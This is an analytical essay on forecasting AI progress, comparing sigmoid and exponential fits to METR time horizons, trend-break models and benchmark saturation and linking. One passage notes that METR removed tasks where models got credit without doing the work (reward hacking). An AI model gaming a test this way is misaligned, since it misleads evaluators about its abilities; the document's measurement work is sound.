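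On a logarithmic scale, a rough reconstruction of the sigmoid misses most of the history that METR's line describes. The reconstruction is a logistic with a ceiling of 200 minutes and a midpoint on 6 June 2025, drawn through the 39 minutes that Kwa and colleagues give for o1. It implies a horizon of 22 seconds for the original GPT-4, while METR's estimate was about 5 minutes. For GPT-2 it gives about a quarter of a millisecond, which is too short by a factor of more than 8,000.

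The exponential's large error seems to come mostly from predicting horizons that were too short, so it isn't evidence of a slowdown either. METR's central extrapolation reaches a horizon of 167 hours, one month of human work, in mid-2029. Tracing that line back at one doubling every 207 days gives about 58 minutes for o3 and 85 minutes for GPT-5, but their measured horizons were 92 and 137 minutes. Misses of that size on these two models would account for about three quarters of the exponential's total squared error. The sigmoid fits recent models better, and so scores better in the table, because its early part rises much faster than METR's exponential.

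Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison of errors is unfair because the fits minimised different quantities, and that every curve was judged on the same data used to fit it. They also describe continued exponential growth as plausible, say that their assumption that abilities multiply needs much more validation, and say they are not offering a rigorous forecast.

The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is a position paper whose full title makes a less cautious claim, that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. *Position* says in its abstract that the inflection point has already passed, though it also calls for stricter ways to evaluate AI forecasts. A sigmoid that fits about as well as an exponential would show that the data cannot exclude a plateau, but not that exponential growth has ended.

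### The horizons measured afterwards

The first measurement above the estimated ceiling of 200 minutes predates the paper. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results on 19 December 2025, and AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview published on 3 January, gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes, 45% above the ceiling. The preprint is dated 4 February, but its list of models ends with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released five days before Opus 4.5.

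Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, and METR first estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours. On 3 March METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted constants from becoming extreme, and two days later Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours. The 95% interval is wide, but even its lower end, 5.3 hours, is well above 200 minutes (about 3.3 hours).

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The timing suggests that the model's time horizon was near or above that limit. The exact number hardly matters for testing the sigmoid, because 16 hours is almost five times the fitted ceiling.

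By November METR had a new suite with much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The figure is rounded and second-hand, and it has no interval.

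The next table compares three of these measurements with the reconstructed sigmoid and with METR's long-run line, which doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029.

| Model | Release | Measured horizon | Reconstructed sigmoid | METR's long-run line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 2.9 hours | 2.6 hours |
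| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours |

The sigmoid and METR's exponential were both far too low, though the sigmoid was slightly closer to the measured value in February 2026. The exponential is easier to correct, because a shorter doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues had already offered as an alternative, brings it near the later results. Faster growth would not help the sigmoid in the same way, because it would still level off at the same ceiling. The model with separate base and reasoning abilities was also too low, since it stayed close to the exponential until July 2026, when the exponential had reached only four or five hours.

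Some of the gap could come from changes in measurement. The sigmoid was fitted to horizons from METR's original task suite, while the later figures come from two newer suites. When METR (2026) introduced the first of these in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values mostly fell within the old intervals. That agreement supports the comparison with Opus 4.6, but it is weaker evidence for the November suite, which extends far beyond the tasks the earlier suites shared.

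Errors in the human times are another possible cause. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that affected all tasks equally would not bring the later horizons under the sigmoid's fitted ceiling, because it would scale both by the same factor. The errors would have to be larger for long tasks than for short ones. This might have happened if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not test. But the bias on long tasks would have to be twelvefold to put GPT-6 Astra under the ceiling.

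### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the Wharton paper first place in a mock hall of fame for sigmoids that forecasters announced too early. Another entry is the United Nations' repeated projections that steady declines in birth rates would level off. He accepts that growth eventually ends and cites the airspeed record, which stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h.

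Alexander would prefer to forecast from an understanding of the process, such as how fast companies can build data centres. For forecasters without that understanding, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. The reasoning is that someone who observes a trend at a random moment in its life is equally likely to find it in its first half or its second. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so he expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it lasts less than two.

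The 22% follows from assuming that the lifetimes of trends have a Pareto distribution, in which very long lifetimes are rare but not negligible. If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is then

1 − (t / (t + s))^a

where a larger a makes long lifetimes rarer. With t = 7, s = 2 and a = 1, the chance is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. For a = 1, seven more years is the median. The average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. To make the average seven more years, as the usual wording of the rule suggests, a has to be 2, and the chance of ending within two years rises to 40%.

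Other assumptions give a wider range:

| Assumption about the trend | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|
| Pareto, median of seven more years | 22% |
| Pareto, average of seven more years | 40% |
| Same chance of ending every year, average of seven more years | 25% |
| Lifetimes spread evenly between zero and ten years | 67% |
| Pareto with a = 1, counted from a change in 2024 | 50% |

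The evenly spread lifetimes represent trends that use up a limited resource. If AI progress depends on spending that cannot keep multiplying, then the longer it has lasted, the sooner we should expect it to end, which is the opposite of what Lindy's law implies. Alexander himself asks what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

The last row of the table follows his own wording, which counts from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's horizons seem to have started growing faster around 2024. Counted from then, the trend was about two years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further acceleration, so the 50% is not the probability of a plateau.

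Events since February 2026 barely test the rule, because the rule with t = 7 and a = 1 gave the trend about a 90% chance of lasting until November, and so did a model in which the trend's age makes no difference. Alexander's examples are not a fair test either, because he chose cases where people had wrongly predicted a levelling-off. A proper test would involve listing many trends in advance, applying the rule to each at a random date, and counting how many lasted.

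The rule is still a useful check on confidence. A forecaster who applied it in February 2026 would have given the trend about a one-in-eight chance of ending within a year. To claim that the trend had already turned, Ge and colleagues needed evidence strong enough to overcome those odds, and a curve fitted to 15 points measured in minutes was not. They did offer a mechanism, as Alexander asks of people who reject the rule, but they took the dates from the curve fit and had no separate evidence on how much further reasoning could be improved.

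### A later plateau

The later measurements rule out a ceiling near 200 minutes on the kind of task METR uses, but they provide little evidence for or against a ceiling of 1,000 hours. At a horizon of 40 hours, a logistic curve with that higher ceiling is only 4% below the exponential it initially followed, and METR's estimates are far too imprecise to detect the difference.

The explanation based on reasoning can also be defended in a weaker form. Ge and colleagues allow that a new breakthrough could extend the growth, so defenders can credit the rise since February to some third component. No results could refute this version, because any further growth would count as another breakthrough. To make it testable, its defenders would need to specify in advance which developments count as new components and how far progress would go without them.

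Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and growth may also stop earlier on other kinds of work. The November update added some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. These results come from a single date, so they show that models are less able at such work but not whether they have stopped improving at it.

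A time horizon need not have a ceiling. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task a human expert can do, however long, at least half the time would have an infinite 50% horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon will have grown faster than any exponential in the period before it. The horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, which is not a physical quantity, so the fact that nothing physical can grow forever does not rule this out. Limits on computing power and money may slow the horizon's growth, but they do not set a maximum task length.

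## What happens to each method when the pace of progress changes?

After a speed-up, a fixed curve averages the old pace with the new one, so its forecasts stay too low for a long time. A state-space model adjusts within several releases, but it also reacts to noise that looks like a speed-up. AI progress has had at least one real change of pace, in 2024, and perhaps a second at Anthropic in late 2025.

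### When did the 2024 speed-up happen?

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models on its Capabilities Index and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises by 6 points a year. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and also starts higher, at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the non-reasoning line is at 132.6.

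Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the change five months sooner, in April 2024, before any reasoning model was available. It found a 90% acceleration, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the slopes as about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

The two analyses used different data. The earlier one went back to December 2021, although Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The choice of model can also change the estimated break date. A fit that requires the two lines to meet cannot represent a jump, so it has to start the faster line early enough to reach the later scores. The lines with slopes of 6 and 14, extended backwards, meet in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A break date of April 2024 is therefore compatible with a jump and a change of slope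 that both happened in September 2024.

Break dates are also sensitive to small errors. The two slopes differ by about 8 points a year, so a one-point error in the height of either line moves the date where they meet by about a month and a half. A forecaster who tries every possible date and keeps the best one will often find a convincing break by chance. Epoch AI's later analysis avoids this search by separating reasoning models from the rest, but a forecaster could only have known in hindsight that this was the right split.

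The evidence that the pace changed is stronger than the evidence for any particular date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Programming and mathematics dominate the three measures that sped up, and AI companies have trained their models heavily on such work because a program can check the answers.

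### METR's doubling times

According to Epoch AI, growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. METR reports doubling times from different starting dates, calculated on both its original tasks and the larger set it introduced in January 2026.

| Models included | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
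| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time shortens down both columns, so the speed-up does not depend on the new tasks, although its size does. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans matters less. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

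The scale may also exaggerate the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, and leading models crossed that range in 2023 and 2024. This cannot explain the whole speed-up, because growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling time of about 113 days.

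Forecasters recognised the change only gradually. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's figures for the period since 2024 were well below both the 135-day and 185-day estimates. In November 2026, METR's doubling time was 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is longer than the earlier 89 days, but METR had changed its tasks again, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown.

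### Did Anthropic speed up again?

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. It used the company's own version of the Epoch index, called AECI, which includes unreleased models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

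The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The scores also mostly cover tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check much of the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

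Public scores alone don't show clearly whether progress has sped up. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Most of this apparent acceleration depends on Fable 5. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the rate is 16 points a year, only 1.3 times as fast as in the first period.

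A single strong model could be a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models could fit a jump at Claude Mythos with no other change, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump raises all later forecast scores by the same amount, whereas a steeper slope adds more each year. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that even the jump might be temporary, if Anthropic trained Mythos with more computing power than its usual trend implies.

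Data on real work at other companies suggest less progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from the Epoch index with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. These figures do not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because growth can be slow on messy work while it is fast on tasks with clear answers.

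The frontier series follows whichever company is ahead, so it can hide differences between companies. A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) argues that the 2024 break came from OpenAI speeding up. Ten of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data are from OpenAI. On this account, Anthropic's pace roughly doubled a year later for the same reason, which put the company in the lead. Each company sped up once, so it would be a mistake to multiply the two accelerations to get a fourfold increase.

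### Fitting one S-curve to two waves

On a logistic or Gompertz curve, the proportional growth rate always falls, so the doubling time always gets longer. The doubling times METR reports have become shorter, which no single curve of either kind can reproduce, whatever its ceiling.

A second wave of growth also causes a badly misplaced inflection point. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of two logistic waves, each 50 points high with speed r = 1 per quarter, and with midpoints in quarters 4 and 14. The score rises quickly to 50%, is almost flat around quarter 9, then rises quickly to nearly 100%.

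The best single logistic with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to quarters 0 to 18, has its inflection point in quarter 9, where it rises fastest, at about 6 points a quarter. At that point the true score was rising by only 0.7 points a quarter, its slowest pace between the two waves. It rose fastest, at 12.5 points a quarter, five quarters earlier and again five quarters later.

### Adding more S-curves

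A natural repair is to add up several S-curves, one for each wave. (The model of base ability and reasoning that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons multiplies them instead.) Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, use

L(t) = a₀ + the sum over all waves of aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

where aᵢ is the height of wave i, mᵢ is its midpoint and wᵢ is its width in time. A larger w means a slower wave. Each wave adds three constants, so three waves need ten.

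They fitted this to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. These are counts of systems, so the results describe activity in the field and not what AI can do. The three waves have these constants:

| Wave | Height (systems) | Midpoint | Width, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 | 2.3 years |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 7.3 years |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 | 4.3 years |

The multi-logistic fit has an R² of 0.9996 and an AIC of 169, against 371 for a single logistic and 444 for an exponential. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI development follows a multi-logistic law, that the current wave was moving fastest around 2024, and that it will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough.

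The close fit does not support the forecast, because a curve with the opposite forecast fits the same history about equally well. That curve is the log-periodic power law, a formula from finance in which growth comes in ever faster waves as a critical date approaches, and its AIC is only 0.3 higher. Cumulative counts also make any rising curve seem to fit better, because each year's total includes all the earlier ones.

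The estimated midpoint of 2024 is also suspect. It falls just after the data end in 2023, and the fitted ceiling is about 2.3 times the 2023 level. Sandberg and colleagues found the same two errors in S-curves fitted too early. Jin and colleagues checked their result against a count of AI papers and again found a midpoint around 2024, but that series also ends in 2023, so the same bias could explain the agreement.

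A sum of S-curves cannot predict when the next wave will come, because the wave's early growth is too small to detect. The midpoints of the first three waves are 36 and 31 years apart. A fourth wave with the same height and width as the third, arriving 31 years after it, would have contributed about 1.3 systems to the total in 2024, less than the fit's typical error of 3.8. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the next wave's timing is uncertain, but they calculate their 95% forecast bands as if it will never come.

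Even past waves are hard to separate. When Jin and colleagues fitted systems from industry alone, the fitted second wave ran from 1950 to 2046. A forecaster can always add another wave after a surprise, which improves the fit to past data but doesn't help predict the next surprise.

### How quickly a drifting slope catches up

A simplified state-space model shows how long the adjustment takes. After each release, the forecaster measures the slope since the previous one and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. That fraction is the gain. Suppose the gain is 0.3, the estimate starts at 6 points a year and the measured slope jumps to 14. After n releases the estimate is

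14 − 8 × 0.7ⁿ

This gives 8.4 after one release, 10.1 after two and 12.7 after five. Epoch AI's record-setting reasoning models arrived 53 days apart on average, so five releases would take about nine months.

A fixed straight line adjusts much more slowly because it gives the old points as much weight as the new ones. A line fitted to ten evenly spaced releases up to the break and five after it has a slope of 8.4, a value the drifting slope reached after a single release.

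A higher gain shortens the delay but makes false alarms worse. The last column of the table shows each gain applied to the 13 reasoning records, starting from a slope of 14. Epoch AI describes these records with one straight line, so an ideal estimate would stay near 14 throughout.

| Gain | Estimate after 1 release | After 5 | After 10 | Range on the real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 14 to 19 |
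| 0.3 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 13 to 26 |
| 0.6 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 8 to 38 |

With a gain of 0.3, the estimate nearly doubles in April 2025 because o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.4 points after only 16 days. A full Kalman filter would react less because it gives less weight to slopes measured over short gaps, but it faces the same trade-off.

Jumps in level also cause false alarms. The reasoning models' initial jump of 4.7 points, spread over a 53-day gap, looks like an extra 32 points a year. A gain of 0.3 would raise the estimated slope by almost 10 points a year, more than the real change of 8, and the excess would take several releases to fade. A local linear trend attributes part of the jump to the level, but it needs later releases to distinguish a jump in level from a change in slope. The disagreement about Mythos is over the same distinction.

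### Models that expect breaks

A local linear trend model usually adds a small random shock to the slope at every step. This suits a pace that drifts gradually better than it suits a break, which is one large change after a long period of stability. There are three common ways to model a break.

The simplest is a break dummy, a variable that is 0 before the break and 1 after it:

score = a + b × t + D × (c + d × (t − τ))

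Here D is the dummy, τ is the date of the break, c is the jump in level and d is the change in slope. Epoch AI's two lines correspond roughly to c = 4.7 and d = 8. Once the forecaster accepts the break, the old slope no longer affects the estimate of the new one, but measuring the new slope still takes time. With the reasoning records' scatter of about 1.2 points around their line and the usual 53 days between releases, the new slope has a standard error of 5.6 points a year after three releases and 1.9 after six. Three releases are therefore too few to distinguish a slope of 14 points a year from one of 6, but six are enough.

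Regime-switching models do not require the forecaster to know when the pace changed. The forecaster specifies a few possible slopes and the chance of moving between them, and each new score updates the probability of being in each regime. Suppose the slopes are 6 and 14 points per year, a switch from slow to fast has a 5% chance at each release, and the fast regime is permanent. Over 53 days, the two slopes imply rises of 0.9 and 2.0 points. Actual rises vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a rise of 2.0 multiplies the odds of the fast regime by only 1.35. After five such rises in a row, the probability of the fast regime is still only 45%.

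This caution prevents many false alarms. It also represents uncertainty better than a single intermediate slope, because the forecast is a mixture of two distinct futures. Cotra's January 2026 forecast was an informal compromise between two such futures. A horizon of five hours would reach 17 hours by the end of the year with a doubling time of 196 days, or 47 hours with one of 109 days. Cotra chose 24 hours, about a third of the way between them on a logarithmic scale. The main weakness of regime switching is that it is limited to the listed slopes. A model with regimes of 6 and 14 points a year cannot represent the 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's chart for Anthropic.

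Heavy-tailed shocks remove that restriction. The forecaster draws the slope shocks from a distribution such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, in which most shocks are small but a few are very large. A shock more than four times the distribution's scale has a probability of about 1 in 36, compared with 1 in 16,000 for a normal distribution. The model can then hold the slope nearly constant for years and still allow a sudden change. However, the ordinary Kalman filter assumes normal shocks, so fitting this model usually requires simulation. The forecaster also has to choose how heavy the tails should be by judgment, because one or two breaks are far too few to estimate it.

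### Can other data warn of a break?

None of these methods can predict a break in the trend from scores alone. The scores available the day before the first reasoning models came out would have been the same whether the next year brought a gain of 6 points or 14. A model that allows for breaks can widen the forecast interval and assign a probability to a change, but it can't predict when the change will come. Advance warning would require data on something that changes before the scores do.

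The forecaster can add such information to the equation for the slope:

slope = b + c × (growth in computing power) + d × (speed-up from AI assistance) + drift

This helps only if the relationship is stable and the forecaster can predict the inputs. Computing power is easier to predict than a new training method, since companies order chips and build data centres well in advance. But it would have been misleading in 2024, when AI progress sped up even though growth in computing power slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. A delay between selling chips and finishing models could explain part of the mismatch, but estimating that delay would mean fitting another constant to a short series. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports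 that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

How companies divide their computing power may affect the pace of progress more than the total does. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links the recent pace to the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a large share of spending and can no longer grow faster than the total. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase per year, but the prediction has another year to run. It shows how a forecaster can expect a change of pace based on information that is not in the scores.

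AI assistance is harder to include because nobody has a good measure of it. EconoTimes reports that some Anthropic employees, in informal polls, put the speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, so by that guess AI contributed about 11 of the extra 14 points. Without AI's contribution, the index would have risen by about 18 points a year, or 1.2 times the earlier pace.

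If AI assistance is speeding up research, the slope would rise with the level of the index, because better models would help produce still better ones. If Anthropic's acceleration is instead a late version of the one OpenAI had in 2024, as nostalgebraist suggests, the new slope should stay roughly constant. The two explanations fit the past about equally well, but the scores they predict diverge as more models come out.

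## What happens when the benchmark itself changes or runs out of hard tasks?

The benchmark itself can also cause a change of pace in the scores. Scores level off when a test has few hard tasks left, even if AI models keep improving. They can jump or fall when the test's makers correct or replace it, even though no model has changed.

### Running out of hard tasks

A harder test can show whether ability has levelled off or only the score has. Suppose three successive models have abilities of 2, 3 and 4 logits, every task on an easy test has difficulty 0, and every task on a hard test has difficulty 4. The models score 88, 95 and 98% on the easy test, so the gain shrinks from 7 points to 3. On the hard test they score 12, 27 and 50%, so the gain grows from 15 points to 23.

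When the hard tasks run out, METR's time horizon becomes erratic rather than flattening, because METR has to extend the fitted curve past its longest tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take humans 12 hours and the curve has a slope of β = 0.6 per doubling of task length. A model that succeeds on 70% of those tasks has a horizon of 32 hours, which rises to 60 hours at 80% and 152 hours at 90%. With ten such tasks, one more success can double the result.

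METR's real suite had few long tasks. The January 2026 version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed humans on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that no task was longer than 30 hours. Within weeks of the release, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". The warning about horizons above 16 hours followed in May.

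A few tasks can therefore determine the result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the 34 public tasks. Most of the difference came from four machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of attempts and its predecessor in 0 to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The problem existed before the suite became saturated. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet had a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours.

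Better performance on short tasks can shorten a model's time horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

When a benchmark runs out of hard tasks, one option is to add assumed scores for harder ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures how long a task the model can do without first reasoning in writing. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the team added 10 fictitious benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed a score of 0% on each. These zeros make the fitted curve fall at longer task lengths, but they also affect the estimated horizon, which is too low if the model could do some of those tasks.

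METR built longer tasks instead. In March 2026, Cotra doubted that METR's evaluation team could create software tasks hard enough to measure the best models through the end of the year. Kinniment and colleagues presented the November 2026 suite under a title that describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". One new task required models to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than humans.

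Adding longer tasks gives scores room to rise again, but it may change the meaning of a doubling. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks. If 40-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 20-hour ones, models will progress from one to the other easily, as they did from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks.

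### How a measured score can fall

The measured score of the best AI model can fall, even though the ability of the best model rarely declines. Costa treats a score as the joint product of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts or agent software, the computing budget, the judge and the date. A change in any of these factors other than the model can lower the score.

| What changed | Example from METR | Effect on the horizon |
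|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 73 added, 15 removed and 53 updated in January 2026 | −57% for one version of GPT-4, +55% for GPT-5 |
| Agent software, with the same tasks | move from its own system, Vivaria, to the UK government's Inspect | o3 from 94 to 78 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 |
| Statistical method | regularisation error corrected in March 2026 | down by up to 20% for recent models |
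| Public tasks left out | test of the January 2026 suite | −40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |

METR removed or revised tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or a model could get credit without doing the work (reward hacking). Reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them, so stricter reviewing lowers a model's horizon. METR also limits how many tokens (pieces of text) an agent may use, and checks whether the limit was high enough, because a higher one can turn failures into successes.

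Some of the changes in the table are partly noise. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old agent software, but when METR ran three models on the enlarged suite with both the old and new software, the horizons hardly differed. The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 shows how much benchmark makers could lower a score by removing questions they suspect a model saw in training, even if it had not seen them.

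### What the running maximum hides

A frontier series does not show falls in score like the one in this invented example, where each model is 2 points better than the last but stricter grading lowers every score from model D onwards by 5 points.

| Model | True score, original grading | Luck | Change in grading | Published score | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +3 | 0 | 73 | 73 |
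| B | 72 | −1 | 0 | 71 | 73 |
| C | 74 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| D | 76 | +1 | −5 | 72 | 74 |
| E | 78 | −2 | −5 | 71 | 74 |
| F | 80 | +1 | −5 | 76 | 76 |

The true score rises by 10 points but the record rises by only 3, so someone who sees only the records would think progress stalled after model C. The full set of published scores shows the drop at model D, which could lead a reader to ask what had changed. Adding the 5 points back brings the final record to 81.

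The record also keeps lucky results. Suppose several models all have a true score of 80%, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected record then depends on how many models companies have released:

| Models tested | Expected record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 81.1% |
| 5 | 82.3% |
| 10 | 83.1% |
| 20 | 83.7% |

The record rises by 3.7 points without any progress, quickly at first and then more slowly, like the top of an S-curve. The record holder's expected score on a retest would be 80%. This bias is smaller when models improve fast, because real differences then outweigh luck. Only errors that differ between models contribute to it, so an unusually easy set of questions adds little, because it raises every model's score and leaves the comparison between them roughly intact.

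To reduce the bias, a forecaster can retest record holders or fit a state-space model to the scores of all leading models, including those that didn't set a record. Deleting the lucky record doesn't work, because the forecaster would need to know which record was lucky.

The same kind of selection affects the longest tasks in METR's suite. METR found that about 80% of its estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length. Many of the longest estimates are therefore probably too high, which lengthens the horizons of the strongest models. One attempt to correct for this added more noise to the task lengths and extrapolated back to no noise. It lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but any reduction from 0 to 60% was plausible. Capping all tasks at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

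### Joining two versions of a benchmark

When a benchmark's makers replace it, analysts often join the old and new series. Costa tested whether this is safe in an audit of public data on 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. Costa had planned to forecast capability milestones, but concluded that the data could not support that analysis without strong extra assumptions.

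To link two versions, Costa took the systems tested on both and fitted

new score = α + β × old score

with both scores on a chosen scale, such as logits. If β is 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount, and an analyst can join the series by adding a constant. If β is above 1, the new version also stretches the differences between models.

The slope β between METR's original suite and its January 2026 version was 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If an analyst joined the two series by shifting the new one up or down to meet the old one, growth would seem to speed up by about a fifth at the join. METR's doubling times since 2024 differ between the two versions by a similar amount.

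This estimate comes from only seven systems. Leaving out one at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. The same calculation on the seven models for which METR published both horizons in January gives a slope of 1.26, and the two versions agree at a horizon of about an hour. The strongest of the seven, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so using this link to translate the 40-hour horizons of late 2026 requires extrapolating it.

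The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of models. For the six systems tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa found these slopes:

| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 (0.793 to 1.159) |
| Probit | 1.043 |
| Raw score | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

A constant shift in logits changes raw scores by different amounts. If a new version of a benchmark is one logit harder, a score of 90% becomes 77% and a score of 70% becomes 46%, so the gap between the two models grows from 20 points to 31. Subtracting 13 points from every old score would give the correct result for the stronger model but put the weaker one at 57% instead of 46%.

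The data are compatible with slopes from about 0.8 to 1.16, so the slope near 1 does not prove that a constant shift in logits is correct. Costa calculates that both comparisons would reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems tested on both of METR's versions and 23 tested on both MMLU tests. Benchmark makers could help by testing each new version on old models from across the whole range of scores, but this becomes impossible once companies withdraw those models.

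Joined series also depend heavily on a few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's January 2026 version, though a different selection of benchmarks would give a different share. All 52 use the same tasks and fitting choices, so they don't independently confirm a trend. If METR overestimated the length of its long tasks, testing another 50 models would not reduce the error.

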